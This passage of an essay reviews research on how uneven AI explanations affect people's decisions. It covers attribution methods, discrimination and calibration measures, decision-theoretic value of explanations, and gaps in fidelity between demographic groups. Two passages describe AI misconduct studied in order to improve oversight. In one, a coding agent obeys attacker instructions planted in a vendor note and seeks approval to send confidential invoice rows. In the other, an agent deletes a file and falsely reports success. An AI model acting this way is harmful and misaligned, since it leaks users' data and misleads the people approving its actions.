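# How uneven AI explanations affect people's ability to make informed decisions

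## What makes an explanation good and a decision informed

AI systems that make recommendations often explain them by giving reasons. A program that scores loan applications lists the figures that counted against the applicant, a chatbot writes a paragraph in support of its answer, and a coding agent (a language model that runs commands and edits files for someone) describes its next step and waits for approval. The person who receives a recommendation with its explanation has to decide whether to follow it.

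*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an accurate request does not lead to an informed decision. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the external auditor summary totals only. Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing instructions planted by an attacker, and it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Everything in the request is true, but it leaves out the one fact the decision depends on, which is what the agent made the file from. A user who agrees to the request therefore sends the auditor the data they wanted to withhold.

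### Forms of explanation

A feature attribution lists how much each input pushed a prediction up or down. If the model is a simple weighted sum, the list comes straight from the weights. For opaque models, software has to estimate the list from outside the model. LIME, a common method, repeatedly alters a case's inputs, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP, also common, averages the difference each input makes when it is added to various combinations of the others. Both methods approximate what the model did, as Fok and Weld (2023) point out in *In Search of Verifiability*. A related kind of explanation gives a rule instead of a list. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) used a method that searches for a short if-then rule whose conditions are enough to keep the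 prediction the same, even when the other inputs change.

Explanations by example show the person other cases. The software may retrieve the most similar cases from the model's training data or look for the smallest change to the current case that would have reversed the prediction.

A narrative explanation is ordinary prose, usually written by a language model in the same way it writes any other text. Sometimes the model works from attribution scores, but often it has only the case and the answer. The explanation may well match the computation that produced the answer, but nothing in the procedure guarantees this.

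An agent's explanation describes an action it has taken or intends to take. The program around the model can assemble this description automatically from the command it is about to run, or the model can write it. The automatic version at least shows the real command, but the model's version may not match what happened. Hossain and colleagues therefore built their experimental display from a separate record of the agent's actions rather than from the agent's description of them.

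### Four dimensions of quality

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the output (papers on feature attributions often call this fidelity). It is correct if its statements about the case are true, complete if it contains the details the decision depends on, and clear if the intended reader can understand it in the time available. An explanation can have any of these qualities without the others.

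Clear but incorrect explanations are easy to find. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files. In one, the agent erased a file and then clearly but falsely reported that no problems had occurred.

Explanations are also often faithful but unclear. Fok and Weld give the example of a large linear model, whose numerical weights are exactly what produced its prediction but which no one could use to check it. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, showed after a user asked it to replace one word in one file. It contains a dense line of shell script that tests whether the file exists, makes the substitution and searches the result. Short commands can be just as unhelpful because they show too little. A request to run a script called setup.py is clear and faithful,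 but approval covers whatever code the script contains. Zhong and colleagues count such uninformative prompts among the causes in 31 of their 290 reports. Because they gathered reports of misuse, this figure shows that the problem occurs in practice but not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

An example from Fok and Weld shows that an explanation can be faithful without being complete. A film review opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI labels the review positive and highlights the passages that most influenced its label. The highlights may be perfectly faithful, but a reader who looks only at them cannot tell that the label is wrong.

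An unfaithful explanation can also be useful. Suppose someone asks an AI where Einstein was born, and it answers "Ulm" and points to a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia. That sentence settles the question even if it played no part in producing the answer. Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than whether the explanation lets the person check the recommendation. That seems right for simple factual questions, but it helps much less when there is nothing to check the recommendation against. No explanation lets a judge verify today that a defendant will reoffend next year. Fok and Weld also grant that, over many decisions, faithful explanations may teach people what a system can and cannot do.

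The correctness of an explanation is separate from the correctness of the recommendation. An AI can reach the right answer for a bad reason, and a person who spots the bad reason may reject the answer.

The quality of explanations also varies between systems, as when one agent shows only a command and another adds its likely effects. It can vary between cases within a single system. Highlighted text is enough to confirm Einstein's birthplace but misleads users about the film, although the two explanations look alike on the screen. Quality also varies between groups of users, because a system administrator can read the Codex script at a glance, but someone who uses an agent to avoid programming can't. The average over all users may be acceptable even when the explanations don't help one group.

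Variation between cases is probably the hardest kind of unevenness for a decision-maker to handle. People can compare two products before choosing one, but after twenty good explanations from a single system, they have good reason to expect the next one to be good too.

### What counts as an informed decision

An informed decision rests on a correct understanding of the relevant facts, including how far the AI's advice can be trusted in this case. It differs from a correct decision, since a coin toss is sometimes correct and a patient who chooses the best surgeon available may still have a bad outcome. Fok and Weld add the case of two identical loan applications with identical advice, which even a lender who understood them fully would have no basis for treating differently, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults.

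Reliance means following the AI's recommendation. Over-reliance is following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both terms depend on whether the recommendation turned out to be right, so they show little about how well a person understood a single case, though they become more useful over many cases.

Researchers test whether decisions are informed in three main ways. To measure comprehension, they quiz people on the facts of the case. To measure discrimination, they take the share of right recommendations that people follow and subtract the share of wrong ones that they follow. The score is 0 for people who cannot tell right advice from wrong and 1 for people who always can. To measure calibration, they ask people how sure they are and compare the answers with how often those people are right.

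Hossain and colleagues collected the numbers for all of these in a study with 80 volunteers. Each volunteer saw one of four displays and decided whether to approve each of 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. The discrimination column below is the difference between the two approval rates.

| What the display showed | Comprehension | Safe requests approved | Unsafe requests approved | Discrimination | Brier score |
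|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 57.1% | 91.7% | 55.0% | 0.37 | 0.210 |
| The same, with exact details of the action | 67.9% | 90.0% | 43.3% | 0.47 | 0.187 |
| Exact details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 76.7% | 87.5% | 32.5% | 0.55 | 0.164 |
| The facts of the full log, with the combined consequence spelled out | 81.7% | 85.8% | 24.2% | 0.62 | 0.143 |

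Comprehension, discrimination and the Brier score all improved from each display to the next, but people also approved slightly fewer of the safe requests and took longer to decide. The median decision took 33 seconds with the consequence spelled out, compared with 16 seconds with the short description. Most of the gain came from adding facts. The last two displays contain the same facts, and after adjustment the better-organized one reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister the analysis and call it exploratory.

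### What comprehension and calibration miss

A comprehension test covers only what the researcher thought to ask. A person can also answer every question about a case correctly without knowing whether the AI is reliable on similar cases, or understand the danger and still click "approve" out of habit.

Asking people whether they understand is easier than testing them, but it measures how well they think they understand. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners who use agents. While 73.0% said that they fully understood the agents' behaviour, 62.6% expressed doubt about what agents claimed to be doing. When the same researchers interviewed 18 practitioners at length, almost half described their understanding as partial or absent. The researchers warn that people tend to overrate their understanding.

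People can be well calibrated without being able to tell which of their answers are right. Someone who states 70% confidence on every case and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score in the table penalizes such uniform confidence to some extent. It is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. But it also falls whenever people become more accurate, even if they are no better at telling which answers are right. Overall accuracy in the study rose from 68.3% with the short description to 80.8% with the last display. Reviewers who stated their group's average accuracy every time would have scored about 0.217 and 0.155. The actual scores, 0.210 and 0.143, are only a little better, so most of the apparent gain in calibration could be a gain in accuracy.

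Some studies use "calibrated" more loosely. Alufaisan and colleagues describe their participants' confidence as fairly well calibrated because it had a correlation of 0.48 with accuracy. This shows that people were more often right when they felt surer, but they could still have been far too confident throughout.

### Why accuracy can rise without better judgement

Discrimination matters because counting correct decisions instead can mislead. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice and is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, people follow 56 of the 80 right recommendations and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting the other 8 wrong recommendations also gives the right answer, so people decide correctly in 56 + 8 = 64 cases. With explanations, they follow 64 of the right recommendations and 14 of the wrong ones, so they decide correctly in 64 + 6 = 70 cases.

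| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 56 | 12 | 64 | 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 |
| With explanations | 64 | 14 | 70 | 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 |
| Following everything | 80 | 20 | 80 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0 |

Accuracy rose by six points, while discrimination stayed the same. People followed more of both the right and the wrong advice, which raised accuracy because most of the advice was right. As the last row shows, people who follow all the advice without reading anything get the best score in the table.

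A little algebra shows how general this is. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *a* the share of right ones that people follow, and *d* their discrimination. Then

share of correct decisions = (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*a* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

If *d* stays the same, a rise in *a* increases accuracy when *p* is above one half and reduces it when *p* is below one half. If the AI were right in only 40 of the 100 cases, the same shift in behaviour would reduce correct decisions from 52 to 50.

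An experiment on explanations needs a group that sees the recommendation without the explanation, and it needs to report results for right and wrong advice separately. Alufaisan and colleagues did both, with 300 participants who predicted people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend. On the income task, participants with advice and explanations did better than participants with no AI, but those with advice alone did about as well, so the improvement isn't evidence that explanations helped. Participants followed right advice more often than wrong advice, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, but explanations made no significant difference to this ability.

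The example also bears on a dispute about over-reliance. Judged by outcomes, the people with explanations over-relied 14 times and under-relied 16 times. But 16 of the 22 recommendations they rejected were right, so if only accuracy matters, they should have followed more of them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definitions can cause this kind of confusion. A team that scores below the AI alone seems to rely on it too little, but researchers who apply those definitions often blame over-reliance. Guo and colleagues propose measuring separately how often people follow the AI when they disagree with it, and how much they lose by following it in the wrong cases. They call the second measure "discrimination loss" and count it in payoffs, so it differs from the discrimination in the table.

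### An old formula and its limits

The discrimination formula comes from medical statistics. Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, wanted a single number for how well a test separates diseased from healthy people. Youden's index is sensitivity plus specificity minus one (Weisstein, *Youden's J Statistic*). Discrimination is the same index with "right recommendation" in place of "diseased" and "followed" in place of "tested positive". Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, calls this quantity informedness and warns that a less informed system can score higher on accuracy than a more informed one. The index can drop as low as −1, which for advice would mean following all the wrong recommendations and none of the right ones. The textbook chapter *Binary diagnostic tests* calculates a value of 0.83 for mammography in one study, compared with 0.10 in the example above.

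The discrimination score doesn't show which kind of error a person tends to make. The same chapter notes that a test with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 gets the same score as one with those figures reversed. Similarly, a person who follows 90% of right recommendations and 30% of wrong ones has a discrimination of 0.6, and so does a person who follows 70% of right ones and 10% of wrong ones. If following a wrong recommendation would leak confidential invoices, the second person is a much better reviewer.

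Discrimination also implicitly weights the two kinds of error. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, points out that using the index to set a threshold means accepting a particular ratio between the costs of the two errors, fixed by how common the disease is, and doubts that this ratio reflects what decision-makers want. In the 100-case example, following one wrong recommendation lowers discrimination by 1/20 and rejecting one right recommendation lowers it by 1/80, so the measure treats the first mistake as four times as bad. Someone protecting an auditor's inbox might consider it forty times as bad. Accounting for the actual stakes requires the value of information, which is how much a piece of information raises the expected result of the best decision someone can make with it.

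## What decision theory says about good, poor and mixed explanations

Working out what an explanation is worth requires first specifying the decision it should improve. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) describes a decision by its possible states (the facts that matter but the decision-maker doesn't know), the available actions, and a utility function that scores each action in each state. Anything the decision-maker sees before choosing is a signal.

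Their running example is a doctor deciding whether a patient needs a biopsy. The signals are the patient's scan and records, an AI's risk score, and an explanation of that score. The utilities are as follows.

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 1 | 0 |
| No biopsy | ε | ε |

The constant ε lies between 0 and 1, and Guo, Ustun and Hullman set it to 0.5 to demonstrate their method. At 0.5, a needless biopsy and a missed disease are equally bad mistakes, because each scores 0.5 less than the correct decision. Few doctors would weigh them equally, and a lower ε makes the missed disease the worse mistake. When the right weighting is in doubt, the researchers also show how to repeat the calculation for every weighting and keep the lowest result.

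### The ideal agent

The framework uses an ideal agent as its standard. This is an imaginary decision-maker who knows how often each signal accompanies each state. On seeing a signal *v*, the agent uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each state *s* now is, and takes the action *a* with the highest expected utility *u*. The agent's average score over all signals is

*R*(*V*) = average over *v* of [ max over *a* of E( *u*(*a*, *s*) | *v* ) ].

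Without a signal, the agent knows only how common each state is and has to take the same action every time, which gives

*R*(∅) = max over *a* of E( *u*(*a*, *s*) ).

The value of information is the difference, *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of patients have the disease. A biopsy for everyone scores 0.40 and a biopsy for no one scores 0.50, so the best score without a signal is 0.50. Suppose also that a scan sorts patients into two equal groups, and 70% of one group and 10% of the other have the disease. The agent orders biopsies for the first group, scoring 0.70, and none for the second, scoring 0.50. The average is 0.60, so the scan is worth 0.10. If the rates were 45% and 35% instead, the scan would still contain information about the disease, but it would be worth nothing, because the agent would order no biopsies for either group.

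### Why an explanation adds nothing for the ideal agent

Let *X* be the features of the case, *Ŷ* the AI's prediction and *Z* the explanation. Proposition 1 of the paper is that

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*).

A method such as SHAP computes its explanation from the features and the prediction. An agent who has both could run the same computation, and so already knows what the explanation will be. Seeing it doesn't change the agent's probabilities, and therefore doesn't change the agent's actions. The formal proof uses the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that a signal someone could produce from another signal is never worth more than the original, whatever the decision. For the same reason, an agent who has all the model's inputs gains nothing from its prediction either.

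If such explanations help people, it is because people have limits that the ideal agent lacks. Some people can't extract all the information in the features, and a list of the important features may make this easier. Others form the right beliefs but choose carelessly, and an explanation may help them see when they can adopt the AI's answer. People who have no idea how the AI's advice relates to the truth are harder to help. Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that these people need a direct statement of that relationship, such as the probability that the AI is right.

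The proposition holds only if the explanation comes entirely from information the agent already has. A language model with a search tool can break this condition by finding a test result that is missing from the doctor's file. That result is new evidence and could change even the ideal agent's decision. The same is true of facts hidden from the person who decides, such as the origin of report.csv in the invoice case. The proposition still applies if the model has only the case and its own answer, because random variation in its wording reveals nothing about the state. The model's general medical knowledge might teach a real doctor a lot, but it adds nothing for the ideal agent, who is assumed to know already how features and outcomes go together.

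*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested which changes to a language model's justification help readers notice that an answer is wrong. Neither rewording the justification nor making it express calibrated confidence helped. On factual questions, adding the results of outside fact-checking helped, as we would expect from the proposition. On maths problems, comparing the answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem helped. Those attempts contain no new evidence, because a maths problem already determines its own answer, so the comparison must help because readers have a limited ability to work that answer out.

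The readers in those tests were language models. In a separate study by Zhu and colleagues, 19 students judged 83.6% of maths answers correctly without justifications and 80.9% with them. Language models that had to judge the same material without first working through the problems improved from 55.0% to 84.8% with justifications. The justifications helped only the readers who couldn't do the work themselves.

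### Three ways to value an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman define three values. In the table, *A* stands for the decisions that people make without the explanation.

| Value | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅) | The most that anyone could gain by using the features of each case |
| Human-complementary | *R*(*X*) − *R*(*A*) | The part of this gain that people's own decisions don't yet capture |
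| Behavioural | Average score with the explanation − average score without it | What the explanation changed in an experiment with people |

To calculate *R*(*A*), they give the ideal agent people's decisions as a signal. This separates what people know from how well they act on it. The distinction between the first two values matters because good information is worth little to someone who already has it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same point about AI advice in general. An AI may be valuable to a novice but nearly worthless to an expert, and a more accurate AI may be no more useful to the expert if it has improved only at what the expert already knew.

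Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied the biopsy example to MIMIC-IV and MIMIC-CXR, two large collections of hospital records and chest X-rays. The disease was cardiac dysfunction, which they inferred from blood tests. The theoretic value was about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the score without any signal. They trained a model on the X-rays and produced four kinds of explanation for its predictions. For an ideal agent who saw only the explanation, the two kinds that showed similar patients were worth more than LIME or SHAP, but all four were worth far less than the features themselves.

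The human-complementary value was also about 0.12. Both values start from the same *R*(*X*), so the simulated doctors' decisions must have given the ideal agent almost no useful information. The researchers generated those decisions by applying fixed rules to labels from the radiology reports. The hospital figures therefore show that the records contain useful information, but not how much of it real doctors miss.

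The framework's main weakness is that its ideal agent is so unlike a real person. An ideal agent who sees a maze already knows the way out, so highlighting the route has no value for the agent, though it might save a person several minutes. The theoretic value is also the same for a superb explanation as for gibberish. Guo, Ustun and Hullman consider this an advantage, because it stops researchers from testing explanations on tasks where there is nothing to gain. This is a fair defence, but researchers still need experiments with people to find out which explanations are good.

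### What happened when people saw explanations

Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed two published experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). In the other, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive, and the effects of four types of explanation ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.

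The framework may explain the difference. Without explanations, people's decisions about the hotel reviews captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, so they had a lot to gain. On the other task, the explanations contained almost nothing that people's decisions didn't already reflect. A crowdsourced experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) is consistent with this, since people improved more when the AI had more information that they lacked. However, Guo, Ustun and Hullman explained the two older results after the fact, and two experiments are a small sample.

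Much of the 10-point gain in the hotel-review experiment could come from people relying more on the AI, rather than getting better at telling when it was right. A third group saw randomly chosen words highlighted, which gave them no reasons, and their accuracy still rose by 7 points (3 to 10). In an earlier reanalysis of the same experiment, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that the AI consistently outperformed the participants, so following it more often could raise accuracy by itself. The behavioural value counts both kinds of gain alike.

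The 2024 reanalysis separated the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment with logic questions from a law-school admission test, people followed the AI somewhat too often overall, but this accounted for very little of their loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and explanations didn't significantly reduce that loss. With the hotel reviews, this second kind of loss was smaller when people saw the AI's accuracy than when they saw highlighted words. Real people have to learn how often the AI is right, which the ideal agent knows from the start.

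### When good and poor explanations come mixed

These experiments compare one method of explanation with another, as if each method were equally good in every case. This example uses invented numbers to show what can happen when quality varies from case to case. An AI gives yes-or-no advice and is right 80% of the time. The decision-maker can't judge the case without help, so the only clue is whether the explanation looks sound or flawed. A good explanation looks flawed 90% of the time when the AI is wrong and 10% of the time when it is right. A poor one looks flawed half the time, whether the AI is right or wrong. The score is again the share of correct decisions.

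| Explanations in 100 cases | Appearance | AI right | AI wrong | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All good | Sound | 72 | 2 | Follow |
| All good | Flawed | 8 | 18 | Reject |
| All poor | Sound | 40 | 10 | Follow |
| All poor | Flawed | 40 | 10 | Follow |
| Half good, half poor, unlabelled | Sound | 56 | 6 | Follow |
| Half good, half poor, unlabelled | Flawed | 24 | 14 | Follow |

Someone who always follows the AI scores 0.80. With good explanations, the person follows the advice that looks sound and rejects the rest, deciding correctly in 72 + 18 = 90 cases, for a score of 0.90. With poor explanations, the AI is right in 40 of the 50 cases that look flawed, so rejecting its advice there would be a mistake, and the best score stays at 0.80.

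Suppose that half the explanations are good and half are poor. If labels show which are which, the person can use the good ones and ignore the poor ones, and the score is (0.90 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.85. Without labels, 38 explanations look flawed, and the AI is right in 24 of those cases. The best policy is to follow the AI in those cases too, which gives 56 + 24 = 80 correct decisions and a score of 0.80. The good explanations then have no value, just as the scan had none when it sorted patients into groups with rates of 45% and 35%.

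A person who treats every explanation as good does worse still. They reject all 38 pieces of advice that look flawed and make 56 + 14 = 70 correct decisions, an accuracy of 0.70. They follow 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, which gives a discrimination of 0.40, compared with 0 for someone who follows everything, but they make ten more mistakes per hundred cases than that person.

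More generally, let *q* be the share of good explanations. With labels, the best score is 0.80 + 0.10*q*. A person who trusts every explanation scores 0.50 + 0.40*q*, which exceeds the 0.80 from blind reliance only when *q* is above three quarters. Below that point, unlabelled explanations can't improve on blind reliance. At *q* = 0.9, they raise the score to 0.86, and labels would raise it to 0.89.

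The result depends on strong assumptions, above all that nothing about an explanation hints at its quality. An experienced user may learn that the AI explains some kinds of case badly, and this knowledge works as a partial label. Even in the unlabelled mix, it is better to reject whatever looks flawed if following wrong advice does more than 24/14 (about 1.7) times as much harm as rejecting right advice. The confidential invoices would surely meet this condition.

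The person may also have a third option: checking the case. Suppose they can ask a colleague who always finds the right answer. Checking the 38 cases that look flawed in the unlabelled mix would correct 14 errors, an average of about 0.37 per check. Checking randomly chosen cases would correct an average of only 0.20 per check. Mixed explanations can therefore help the person choose which cases to check, provided that checking doesn't take too much time or effort.

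### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh this effort whenever they receive advice. They can engage with the task, by solving it alone or checking the AI's answer, or they can rely on the AI, which takes almost no effort but means accepting its mistakes. An explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes engaging much easier. On this account, many earlier experiments found no benefit because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task.

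The researchers tested the idea in five studies with 731 crowdworkers, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its usual explanation was a highlighted route, which passed through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

| Change | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Highlighted route added in a small or medium maze (10×10 or 25×25) | No notable difference |
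| Highlighted route added in a large maze (50×50) | Lower |
| Route highlighted instead of written out as a list of turns, in medium and large mazes | Lower |
| Route also turns blue after it crosses a wall, in a large maze | Fell to zero among 15 people |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer, in a large maze | Lower |

Written directions described the same kind of route as the highlights, but they were less clear and so worked no better than no explanation. The effect of the bonus suggests that over-reliance is partly a choice people make for a reason, not just a fixed bias.

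The last study measured how much pay people would give up to have an explanation. Participants gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for highlights in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as support for their account. But highlights hadn't notably reduced over-reliance in medium mazes, so people will apparently pay for an explanation that saves them effort whether or not it reduces over-reliance.

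The account is hard to refute. If an explanation fails to help, one can always say that it didn't reduce the effort of checking enough. Vasconcelos and colleagues said this about the medium mazes and about two earlier studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They stopped those studies early because the effect didn't seem large, and later suggested that even the long passages had been too easy to skim. They may be right, since many participants reported skimming. But a convincing test would first measure the effort of checking, then use it to predict the effect on over-reliance.

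The explanations in the maze studies also separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly. A route through a wall appeared in every wrong case and in no right one, which makes these explanations better than the good ones in the illustration above. The researchers chose this deliberately and point out that real systems don't provide such explanations. When quality is mixed, people have to put in the effort of checking an explanation before they know whether it was worth checking, which probably makes relying on the AI more attractive.

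Making checking easier may not be enough in a group either. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who copy each other's habits. In one setting, with a weak AI and hard tasks, easier checking didn't reduce the losses from bad decisions. Making it highly visible that others were checking led nearly everyone to check. The simulation's model of checking is stylized, but it includes the influence of other people, which experiments on isolated individuals leave out.

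### Do explanations have to make answers verifiable?

Fok and Weld make the stronger claim that explanations help a person and an AI together outperform either one alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer. They compare a maze to a class of problems in computer science where finding a solution is slow but checking one is fast. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished one by going through the connections once. Similarly, checking a route through a maze takes only as long as following it.

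When people can verify answers, even a bad AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who classifies 80% of images correctly without help and is then given an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the explanations always reveal whether the AI is right, this person accepts the correct 10% and does the other 90% alone, for an expected accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

An explanation can often verify one answer but not the opposite one. A valid route proves that a maze has a solution, but a route through a wall doesn't prove that it has none. Whether an explanation allows verification also depends on the question. Suppose a maze has three exits and the task is to find the nearest. A route to the exit that the AI recommends doesn't show that the others are further away. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit.

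Fok and Weld's evidence is a list of 29 published results. In 24 of these, the explanations didn't let people verify the AI's answer. People working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone in only three of the 24, and in those three they also did so without explanations. In the remaining five results, the explanations allowed verification, and people working with the AI did better than either alone. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already had access to the published results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and the maze studies are one of the five successes.

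Later work on evidence and sources fits their view. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, distinguishes cues that make an answer easier to check, such as citations, from explanations that only make it look more authoritative. Earlier fact-checking studies had found that fluent summaries could persuade people of false conclusions. In a newer fact-checking experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations quoting the relevant evidence didn't increase over-reliance on wrong advice compared with no explanation. That finding alone doesn't show that the explanations improved people's decisions.

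Guo, Ustun and Hullman reject the claim that explanations must allow verification to be useful. They argue that an explanation can be useful without directly revealing the right answer, because it may help people make better use of what they already know. The good explanations in the illustration support this view. They raise the score from 0.80 to 0.90, even though a flawed-looking explanation doesn't prove the AI wrong: the AI is still right in 8 of those 26 cases. Fok and Weld could reply that verification comes in degrees and that these explanations provide some of it. But if verification includes anything that changes how likely an answer is to be right, their claim becomes almost trivially true. If it means actually checking the answer, the claim is more interesting but probably too strong. A doctor who learns that the AI often fails on scans from older machines hasn't verified its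 answer for today's patient, but has a good reason to look at the scan again if it came from one.

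## How explanation quality is measured and how much it varies

A mix of good and poor explanations is more useful when labels show which are which, but real systems rarely provide such labels. Researchers instead have automatic scores for faithfulness, stability and prose quality, most of which are averages over many cases.

### Scoring faithfulness and stability

Many explanations of an opaque model come from a simpler stand-in. LIME's weighted sum is a stand-in for the model around a single case, and a small decision tree can stand in for the whole model. The usual faithfulness score for a stand-in is its fidelity, or how well its predictions match the original's. For *N* cases,

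fidelity = (1/*N*) Σ *L*( *B*(*xᵢ*), *E*(*xᵢ*) ),

where *B* is the original model, *E* is the stand-in and *L* measures their agreement on case *xᵢ*. If *L* is 1 when the two predictions match and 0 when they don't, a fidelity of 0.90 means that they match in 90 cases out of 100.

A stand-in model can have high fidelity, meaning that its predictions closely match the original's, while relying on different features. If rich people live in certain postcodes, a model that assesses loan applicants by income and one that uses postcode would agree on nearly everyone. SHAP is an extreme case because its feature scores add up to the model's prediction by construction. When it uses all the features, it gets a perfect match however it divides the credit among them.

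Another approach is to change the input and measure how the model's prediction changes. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, hold fixed the five features that an explanation ranks highest, add small random changes to all the others, and record how far the model's predicted probability moves. A large movement suggests that the explanation left out something important. But the score also depends on the model, so the same list of features will score worse if the model reacts strongly to every small change.

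Stability is about whether similar cases get similar explanations. Dai and colleagues add a little noise to a case *x* to get a near-copy *x′*, explain both, and add up the differences between the two sets of feature scores *w*:

instability = average over *x′* of Σ*ⱼ* | *wⱼ*(*x*) − *wⱼ*(*x′*) |.

A method is suspect if it is unstable, meaning that it gives very different explanations for nearly identical cases, because those explanations are unlikely to all be right. But a stable method may still be useless, since a program that gave every applicant the same list of reasons would be perfectly stable.

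### Gaps between groups

Research on whether some groups get worse explanations than others began with two papers from 2022. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and a neural network on each of four standard datasets. They explained the models with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of stand-in for the whole model, then compared the explanations' fidelity between sexes or racial groups.

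Reported gaps between groups are as large as 7%, but their size depends heavily on the measure and the model. The table shows LIME's fidelity gaps in percentage points, where fidelity is the share of matching predictions.

| What the model predicts | Groups compared | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 1.5 | 12.2 |
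| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.3 | 2.4 |

LIME's stand-in model is itself a weighted sum, which may be why it matched the logistic regression more evenly. Overall fidelity was above 85% throughout, so someone who looked only at the average would have missed the large gaps.

The group with worse explanations isn't always the smaller one. For the neural network that predicted income, fidelity in the group with worse explanations was 6.9 points below the average, about a third of the gap between the sexes, so that group must have made up about two-thirds of the sample.

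Balagopalan and colleagues found that fidelity tended to be less equal between groups when LIME or SHAP used fewer features. This is a problem because shorter explanations are usually clearer. Retraining LIME to focus on the cases it got wrong narrowed the fidelity gaps for the neural network on three of the four datasets but didn't close them.

Balagopalan and colleagues used a simulation to study whether such gaps lead to worse decisions. In it, an admissions officer sees a model's prediction of whether a law-school applicant will pass the bar exam, along with an explanation of varying fidelity. As the fidelity gap between men and women grew, so did the gap in how accurately the officer judged them. With over 60,000 people applying to American law schools each year, the researchers estimate that the fidelity gap alone would cause more than 200 wrong decisions. But they set the officer's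 chance of deciding correctly themselves, using figures from experiments on a different task. The simulation therefore assumes, rather than shows, that poor explanations mislead admissions officers, and Balagopalan and colleagues call for studies with real users.

Dai and colleagues compared groups on more kinds of quality: fidelity, stability, consistency (whether a method gives the same explanation when it runs twice on one case) and the number of features in the explanation. Across six explanation methods, three datasets and two kinds of model, they found a significant gap in 30 of 162 comparisons (18.5%). Chance alone would produce about eight. However, each test compared five random splits of a single dataset, so a significant result shows that the gap didn't come from one unusual split, but is much weaker evidence that the gap would appear among new people.

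The two papers report different results for SHAP. Balagopalan and colleagues found no gaps when SHAP used every feature, for the reason given above. Dai and colleagues added noise to the features that SHAP ranked low and found that SHAP was among the methods with the most frequent gaps. An auditor could therefore pass or fail the same software depending on which definition of faithfulness they chose.

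Neither paper measured whether the groups could understand their explanations. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) surveyed more than 300 publications and concluded that no existing metric measures this. Equal fidelity would do little to help users who can't understand the explanations they get.

### Who the explanation is about, and who asked for it

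Language models give researchers more to measure, because their explanations can vary in length, tone and content as well as fidelity. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) asked five models to explain decisions about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal risk. Each pair of prompts gave the same facts and decision, and differed only in details, such as the person's name, that signalled sex, race, age or religion.

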